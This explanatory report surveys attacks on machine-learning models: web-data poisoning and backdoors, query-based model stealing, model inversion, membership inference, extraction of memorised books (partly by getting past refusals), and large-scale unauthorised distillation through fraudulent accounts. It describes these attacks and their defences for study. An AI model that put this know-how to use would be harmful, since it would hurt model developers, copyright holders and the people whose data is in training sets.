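The experiment doesn't show whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a much larger dataset. Clean data includes a lot of text about vaccines but little or none containing a backdoor's trigger, so the balance between false and accurate text could matter more for vaccine misinformation than for backdoors.

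### Propaganda in web archives

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempts to influence language models through the web involve state propaganda. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, judges that the network almost certainly exists to influence chatbots. It can do so without poisoning training data if a chatbot searches the web and repeats what it finds. The chatbot's operator can prevent this by blocking the sites, but blocking them doesn't undo what a model has already learned from their articles.

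DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive covers roughly 2 billion items, so the pages would make up only 0.002% of a release even if they were all in the same one. Developers also filter the archive in their own ways, so a model trained on it may not have been trained on these pages.

DFRLab looked for evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been trained on particular articles by giving the base version, before post-training, an article's opening sentence and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived this article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from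 a Chinese state broadcaster. It could not reproduce material from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The test provided little evidence about the Pravda network itself, because most of the network's articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

Whether a site's text ends up in training data seems to depend a great deal on luck and web design. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, uses a script to load its articles. Common Crawl does not run the script, so its archive contains empty pages. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements are a poor way to poison text datasets for much the same reason.

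DFRLab concludes that outsiders have already compromised the training data of language models, but its evidence supports a narrower claim. RT writes for human readers, and its articles would be in a large web archive even if no one meant to influence a model. A model can recite an article when given the first sentence, but DFRLab did not measure whether it repeats the article's claims when a user asks about Ukraine. DFRLab also says that only complete, expensive retraining can remove such content, but Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training removed most of a planted preference from their larger models.

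### Demonstrated attacks and confirmed harm

Experiments have shown that planted text can enter training data, that a few hundred documents can create a simple backdoor, and that some backdoors survive post-training. There is much less evidence that anyone has used these methods to cause harm. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed the evidence on hidden malicious behaviour in agents, grading controlled demonstrations separately from confirmed incidents. He analysed a scenario in which a dormant implant spreads to many agents and a later message activates it to cause widespread destruction. In material up to 5 August 2026, he found no public record of the complete scenario, but he found separate demonstrations or incidents for its individual parts. Because this scenario is extreme, its absence from the record does not rule out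 smaller attacks.

In news reports, "malicious dataset" can also refer to a dataset that attacks computers rather than a model's training. The one used against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, carried code to run on the platform's computers.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a well-made backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and outsiders can seldom inspect the training data of commercial models. If a model gave slightly more harmful medical answers, tracing them to an attacker would be even harder, because models also learn false claims that people posted in good faith.

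### Provenance, filtering and audits

Data provenance is a record of where each item in a dataset came from and how it has changed since. The hashes proposed by Carlini and colleagues are a simple form of it, but they show only that a file has not changed since the publisher collected it, so a page that was already malicious by then would pass. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments differently from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. Such rules would also discard much honest discussion.

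Filtering by content is difficult if an attack needs only a small number of documents. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents reach a filter. If it catches 90%, the remaining 100 would be too few for the gibberish backdoor, but if it catches only 75%, the remaining 250 would be enough. The attacker can offset a better filter by planting more documents. Rewriting the training text with another model, which some developers already do for other reasons, helps against the cruder attacks. Graf and colleagues found that it removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived.

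Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, giving models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. They tested eleven defences that work on the data, including one that rewrote every answer in the dataset. Another was a language model that they had told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. Filters briefed this way had caught every planted example in four older attacks, but this one caught at most 5.8%.

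In one test, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a dataset that promoted the United Kingdom, then asked it to name its favourite of various things. It named the United Kingdom in 50% of its answers when they had only deleted a random tenth of the data, in 56% after the fully informed filter and in 44% after the rewriting. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The best defence, a classifier trained on samples of the poison, stopped one attack out of four. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

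The attack requires a lot of access to the training data. Most of the experiments poisoned every example in the dataset, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. *Phantom Transfer* is therefore mainly a warning to developers who fine-tune on data from a supplier they have no reason to trust. It also shows that the rule that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough does not hold for every kind of poisoning.

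Anthropic has argued that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the planted data before the defender examines the data and the trained model. *Phantom Transfer* weakens the case for relying on data checks, since even full knowledge of the attack did not make the data safe to use. Draganov and colleagues therefore call for audits of the trained model as well. In their own audits, they asked models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. The answers raised suspicion in every evaluation of models poisoned with the simple form of the attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions worked much less well when the hidden preference appeared only after a trigger.

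They recommend that auditors also examine the model's internal activity, for example by comparing it before and after fine-tuning. This requires access that the developer has but most customers do not. Hu and colleagues put more emphasis on controlling what an agent can do, because a backdoor that makes the agent issue a command is harmless if the surrounding system blocks the command.

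## Copying models and recovering their data through their answers, 2005 to 2024

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can still learn about the finished model by sending it queries. Each answer depends on the model's parameters, so it rules out any parameters that would have produced a different answer, and more detailed answers rule out more. A spam filter that only accepts or blocks a message reveals at most one bit per query. A confidence score, the probability a model assigns to an answer, can carry about 53 bits if the service gives it to 16 digits. The parameters depend on the training data, so answers can also reveal something about that data.

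### Probing a spam filter

Spammers could already test their messages against a filter by opening an account it protected and checking what arrived. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many tests a spammer would need to get a given message through while changing few words. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. Their simulated spammer could add or remove words from lists of 1,000 to 23,000 English words, and learned only whether the filter blocked each version.

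The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In more than half of the successful runs, the final message needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. The spammer failed at the outset in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because swapping words between a spam message and a legitimate one never changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

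The spammer didn't need a copy of the filter, and a full copy would have been much harder to get. For filters that register only whether a word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the spammer can always find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes in a manageable number of queries.

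### Solving for the parameters

Copying becomes much easier when a service returns confidence scores, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·x + β)</sup>)

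Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and β the constant. A model with 20 inputs has 20 weights and one constant, or 21 unknown numbers. Rearranging the formula gives w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)). The attacker knows x and p, so each exact confidence score gives one linear equation. A score of 0.731, for example, means that w·x + β is about 1. The answers to 21 sufficiently different queries determine the whole model. The number of queries needed does not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

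Tramèr and colleagues tested this on models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a logistic regression model with two classes took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Copying a model on Amazon's service that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries, mostly because the researchers also had to work out how Amazon converted the inputs. That attack lasted two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

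Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, do not give such equations because their scores change in jumps, but the scores were often distinctive enough to identify the path an input had taken through the tree. Copying a credit-risk tree on the service BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. BigML let model owners charge other customers for each prediction, so a customer who needed more than 1,150 predictions had a financial reason to copy the model.

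The approach also worked on small neural networks, although their equations are not linear and the attackers had to solve them approximately. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues informed the affected services in February 2016.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Suppose the original classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Copy A is right on 88 of those 90 and on 6 of the 10 that the original got wrong, and it repeats the original's mistakes on the other 4. Its accuracy is 94% and its fidelity is 92%. Copy B gives the same answer as the original on 99 images and correctly classifies the remaining one, which the original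 got wrong. Its accuracy is 91%, but its fidelity is 99%.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) connects these measures to different motives. A thief who wants a working classifier would prefer copy A, while an attacker who wants to study the original's weaknesses would prefer copy B, because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too. High fidelity isn't always necessary for this, though. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack that prepared adversarial examples successfully using a copy that agreed with the original about 80% of the time.

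In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried to copy an image classifier accurately while knowing as little about it as possible. Their attacker could query the classifier but did not know its design, its training data or even what its classes meant. The attacker sent it images from an unrelated collection and trained a new network to reproduce the probabilities it returned. This resembles distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, except that the developer usually also has suitable training images and their correct labels.

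The copies performed well even when their design differed from the original's, and Orekondy and colleagues reported that a reasonable copy of one image-analysis API cost as little as $30. Attackers who have no images can generate them, but they need millions of queries instead of thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Researchers still used Knockoff Nets as a standard test in 2026, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

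*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) reproduced the main result but found that success depended on the design of the networks and on how detailed the answers were. The attacker in these experiments also started from a publicly available network that already recognised many kinds of images, so some of the copy's ability came from that network and not from the target.

A large experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows that training a copy on a target model's answers can work only slightly better than training it on public labels. The target had 193 million parameters, and its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram images. The attackers used it to label about 130,000 public photographs, then trained their own network on the results. This network chose the right label 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the same kind of network trained on the photographs' existing public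 labels and 84.2% for the target itself.

Copying worked far better on a simpler task, reading house numbers from photographs. With 250 queries, the copy was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original. The attackers had all of the original's training images, but not their labels, and used a method that also learns from unlabelled images. Assuming access to those images is generous to the attacker, but the result shows that the number of queries needed depends heavily on what else the attacker has.

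### Why equations do not recover a large model

A copy trained on a model's answers can match the original only so closely, even when the attacker is very well informed. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the original's exact training images and settings, but the copies agreed with the original on only about 93.4% of test images. Training starts from random values and processes the data in a random order, but fixing both raised agreement only to 93.7% because of small variations in the graphics processors' arithmetic. On images altered to fool the original, agreement fell to between 65% and 74%.

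To get a more faithful copy, the attackers calculated the parameters directly, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for simpler models. The networks they attacked had one hidden layer, a layer of artificial neurons between input and output. Each neuron switches on or off at a certain point, and the change in the network's output at that point reveals the neuron's weights. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy matched it on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 1.2 million queries and the copy differed on two images. The attackers needed the network's raw outputs at very high precision, which a commercial service has no reason to provide.

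Even this attack can't recover the exact parameters, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. For example, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves the output unchanged. This hardly matters to an attacker, who can use any of the equivalent versions.

Deeper networks are much harder to recover. The attacker chooses the first layer's inputs but controls the inputs to later layers only indirectly, through the layers before them. Small errors in the first recovered layer also cause larger errors in the next. A language model with 70 billion parameters would require at least 70 billion equations, and nobody has published a practical way to solve such equations for a deep network. Language models also take text as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount and measure the effect.

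Some networks are impractical to copy exactly through queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks whose output is zero except in a tiny region of the input space. With 30 hidden neurons and inputs that can each take 256 values, that region can be as small as one part in 256<sup>10</sup> (about 10<sup>24</sup>), so an attacker might have to search nearly all possible inputs to find it. This is a worst case, and ordinary trained networks may be easier to copy.

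### One layer of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered parameters from commercial language models by attacking only the last layer. This layer takes a list of h numbers that represents the text so far and multiplies it by a table of parameters, W, to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192.

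Because of this difference in size, an attacker can work out h from the scores. Suppose h were 2 and the vocabulary had only three tokens. Each list of three scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane, because the model computes them from just two numbers. With enough of these lists, an attacker could see that they vary in only two dimensions and find the plane's position. In a real model, the number of dimensions in which the scores vary gives h, and the position of the "plane" gives W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

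Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list.

OpenAI allowed the researchers to try the attack on five of its models. They recovered the last layer of two older ones, ada for about $4 with fewer than 20 million queries and babbage for about $12 with fewer than 40 million. The size h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, neither of which had been public. They also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 but withheld the numbers at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not attempt it. OpenAI confirmed that all the sizes were correct.

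OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. The result matters mainly because two ordinary API features revealed secret parameters. A competitor can gain a language model's abilities without its parameters by training another model on its answers, as rival companies have since done on a large scale.

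### Reconstructing faces

Attackers can also use a model's answers to learn about the people in its training data. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart demonstrated model inversion on a system that recognised faces. A model of this kind takes an image x and gives a probability f<sub>i</sub>(x) that it shows person i. The attacker searches for the image that makes this probability as high as possible:

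x\* = argmax over x of f<sub>i</sub>(x)

The search produced recognisable faces of people in the training set, but it was slow for an attacker who could only send queries. According to Tramèr and colleagues, one face took about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing all 40 people in the dataset would have taken around 800,000. They copied the model first, using 41,216 queries, and ran the search on the copy. The faces looked the same as those obtained from the original's parameters.

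The reconstructed image combines whatever features raise the model's score for one name, rather than reproducing a photograph from the training set. It is recognisable because all the training images with that name show the same person. The same search on the class "cat" would not reveal any particular cat. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a less common type of model that leaks training data much more directly. It stores some of its training examples as part of its parameters, so recovering the parameters also recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits.

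### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues described the standard way to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. Models tend to give more confident answers on examples they trained on than on new ones, particularly when they have fitted their training data too closely. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, the attacker can label its answers as coming from members or non-members of its training set. The attacker then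 trains a classifier on these labelled answers and applies it to the target's answers.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models trained on 10,000 shopping records. Half the records they tested had been in the training data, so guessing would have been right half the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% for models built with Google's service and 74% for those built with Amazon's. For a model trained on Texas hospital records, it was over 70%.

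These figures overstate what an attacker could learn when few of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 people were in it, and the attack is right 94% of the time for both members and non-members. It would correctly flag 94 members but also wrongly flag 5,994 non-members, so only 1.5% of the people flagged would have been in the data. The attack is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect that a particular person was included.

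### Memorised text

A language model can give away training data more directly by repeating it. In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts the passage as extracted if the model produces the other 50 exactly. DFRLab's test of Llama with Russian state media articles was similar. The tester must already have the passage, so this kind of test measures memorisation but would not uncover data the tester didn't know.

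In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could also find memorised text without knowing it beforehand. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate hundreds of thousands of passages, and used membership inference to select those most likely to come from its training data. Of 1,800 selected passages, 604 were memorised. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some appeared in only one training document.

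GPT-2 had no training in refusing requests. Post-training made later chatbots much less likely to recite training data in normal use. In 2023, however, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT still contained memorised training data, which certain repetitive prompts made it recite. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages with about $200 worth of queries.

More recent work has recovered entire books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book a model reproduced almost word for word, counting only long, continuous passages. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

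| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and chose whichever worked best, so the table does not rank the models by safety. They also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, had memorised to an unusual degree. They tried eleven books still under copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of two copyrighted books and two older ones.

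The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, and these figures may not apply to them.

Because *Harry Potter* is already widely available, the finding matters more for copyright law than for confidentiality. In two US cases, judges ruled that training a language model on copyrighted books can be fair use, but noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court found that both the memorised text inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright, though that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

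Customers who can fine-tune a model may be able to recover more than those who can only query it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning led GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to recall passages from copyrighted books verbatim. For each author, the researchers fine-tuned the models on some books and tested them on others, 81 in total. The test prompts contained plot summaries instead of the books' own words, so a long exact match could not have come from the prompt.

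### Coarser answers and limits on queries

The obvious defence against copying is to make each answer less informative. A service can round its confidence scores, report only the most likely classes, or give only a label. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to their attack on logistic regression with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than one using labels alone.

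Removing the confidence scores increased the number of queries needed by a factor of about 50 to 100. For logistic regression with several classes, the average rose from 260 queries to 26,000, and the copies still matched the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs. Copying small neural networks with about 99% agreement took 108,200 queries on average, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would be cheaper than paying for predictions. Removing the scores also affects honest customers, such as a bank or a doctor who may need to know whether a model's confidence is 51% or 99%.

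Coarser answers offer little protection against an attacker who trains a copy on them. When Jagielski and colleagues limited the Instagram-trained classifier to returning its five highest probabilities out of 1,000, the copies were about as accurate as before. But any of the usual restrictions on output defeated their attack for recovering small networks exactly, because it relied on very precise numbers.

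Carlini and colleagues discuss narrower restrictions for language models. A provider could stop customers from adjusting token scores, but some use this feature to control the form of the output. It could instead forbid adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which would make their attack about ten times more expensive. Adding enough random noise to the scores would also work, but would make the model less useful.

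Limits on the number of queries make an attack take longer or require more accounts. To enforce a limit across accounts, a provider has to pool records of all its customers' queries, which creates a new privacy risk. Limits also don't stop attacks that need few queries, and copying a logistic regression model took only 41 on average. Providers can look for suspicious patterns instead, but an attacker who sends ordinary photographs in a fixed order gives them little to detect. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated such detectors.

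A provider can train a model to refuse to reproduce memorised text and can check its answers against a list of protected works. Ahmed and colleagues extracted memorised text from commercial systems that had safeguards of this kind. A filter that looks for exact matches misses a passage with slightly different punctuation, while one that accepts approximate matches blocks legitimate quotations.

### Watermarks

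A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that helps its owner recognise a copy. The provider of a classifier could deliberately give wrong answers to a small, secretly chosen share of queries and keep a record of them. If a suspected copy makes the same mistakes, it probably learned them from the original. Honest customers receive wrong answers too, and at a rate of 1 in 500, a customer who sends 10,000 queries gets 20 of them.

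Watermarking does less damage to text, because there are often several good ways to continue a sentence. The provider can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and make the model slightly favour one half. In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words would come from the favoured half, and the chance of 130 or more would be less than one in 50,000. A student model trained on many watermarked answers can pick up the same preference. The provider can test for this if it can get enough of the student's output.

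The preference has to be strong enough to detect but weak enough not to spoil the writing. It works poorly where only one answer is right, as in arithmetic or quotations. An attacker can also weaken it by having another model rephrase the answers before training on them. Even a watermark that survives only gives the provider evidence to use after the copying, and does not prevent it.

### Differential privacy

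Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means the two datasets lead to nearly the same range of models, so the trained model reveals little about whether the record was in the training data. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

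The definition limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. If ε is 1, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise that estimate above e / (1 + e), or about 73%. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 52%. If ε is 8, it is 99.97%, which is almost no protection in the worst case. Calling a model differentially private therefore means very little unless the developer also gives ε.

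The noise that hides individual records also hides real patterns, so accuracy falls as ε gets smaller. It tends to fall most for rare cases, because a model can learn a common pattern from thousands of noisy examples but may have only a handful for an unusual disease. Training also takes more computing power.

The guarantee applies to one record, and it weakens when the same information appears in several. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 5 for a passage that appears in 50 records, and the 52% limit rises to over 99%. Differential privacy therefore suits medical data with one record per patient better than it suits a famous book that thousands of web pages quote. Removing duplicates before training helps, since models memorise repeated text more readily, but it is hard to find every partial quotation.

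Differential privacy for training data does not prevent an attacker from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues illustrated this with a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private because no record has any effect, but an attacker can still recover the weights with a few queries. The researchers suggested applying differential privacy to the model's parameters, so that an attacker could not use the answers to tell similar models apart, but left open how this would work.

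## Unauthorised distillation of language models at industrial scale, 2023 to 2026

Attackers needed millions of queries to recover a single layer of a commercial language model, and they learned little from it about what the model could do. A company that only wants similar abilities can instead train its own model, the student, on the ordinary answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Most AI developers use this method, called distillation, often with their own models as teachers. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. In 2026 US companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of doing so on a very large scale, partly through tens of thousands of fake accounts.

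### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible answers. The APIs of commercial language models don't reveal enough for this, as Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Developers now mostly use the word for training on the teacher's text. They send the teacher a prompt x, collect its response y, and adjust the student's parameters φ to make this sum as small as possible:

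−Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>φ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in the response, and p<sub>φ</sub> is the probability the student assigns to it given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.25 adds about 1.39 to the sum, and if training raises that probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.69. Over many responses, the student becomes more likely to produce what the teacher would have produced. The formula does not use the teacher's parameters, so the two models can differ in size and design.

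Distillation can work with fairly little data because the student has already learned language and many facts in pretraining. The teacher's responses mainly show it how to use that knowledge, such as by breaking a problem into steps, so responses that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this and several similar projects. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

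A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers or write practice problems for it. All of this is routine, and OpenAI and Anthropic distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the chip company Nvidia distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another. The lawyer asked whether that meant yes, and Musk answered "Partly".

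### From Alpaca to DeepSeek R1

In 2023, academic projects such as Stanford's Alpaca showed that small open models could gain substantial abilities by training on the outputs of commercial ones. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) puts the cost of copying an ability this way at tens of dollars for a few thousand queries. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models. Open-source developers worried for a time that the companies would cut off their access, but Lambert knows of only one prominent case before the dispute with the Chinese companies.

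The conflict became international in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing its restrictions to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek sent queries through third-party services that disguised their origin. Google had let users see the reasoning of its Gemini models but soon hid it. Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason.

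### Many accounts, one campaign

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it divided as follows:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
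| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

The three counts add up to at least 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but an account that sent 690 prompts over three months would average fewer than eight a day, which is normal for someone who uses Claude at work. Usage varied widely between accounts, however. Anthropic linked Moonshot to "hundreds" of accounts, which would mean an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each.

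In a letter of 10 June 2026 that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, and a programmer working with a coding agent could easily send more.

A limit on each account would therefore have caught little, so Anthropic looks for similarities between accounts. If 400 accounts each send 50 versions of the same request for expert data analysis, no single account looks odd, but together they send 20,000 nearly identical prompts aimed at one ability. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

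The accounts often belonged to resellers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so developers there buy access from proxy services that spread requests over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes distillation harder to detect and puts innocent users at risk. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US think tank SCSP, acknowledges that using a proxy doesn't prove a customer is distilling.

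Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions. It cited internet addresses and request metadata, which in some cases led to particular researchers or senior staff, and said some other companies had seen the same activity. It reported catching MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it said, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic published counts and descriptions but not the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. SCSP labels the figures as allegations by the provider.

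### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Besides using proxies, the companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

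The agencies recommended three immediate actions to US AI companies:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.
- Subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training.
- Share information among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may be invisible to each of them.

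Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The agencies listed twelve US models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which were released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek also updated V3 and R1 during 2025, which could explain some of the listed models but not the last three, which came out after the stated period. The agencies may have combined evidence from several periods. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, especially since the agencies published no underlying evidence.

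China's foreign ministry answered the next day. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, also reports the commerce ministry's earlier claim that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

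DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. As of 10 September, neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, any of the companies had answered the specific allegations (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials had been slightly more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

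### How much distillation contributes

The agencies claimed that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, rather than a supplement. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence for it. A large campaign shows that a company thought the data was worth collecting, but not how much worse its models would have been without it.

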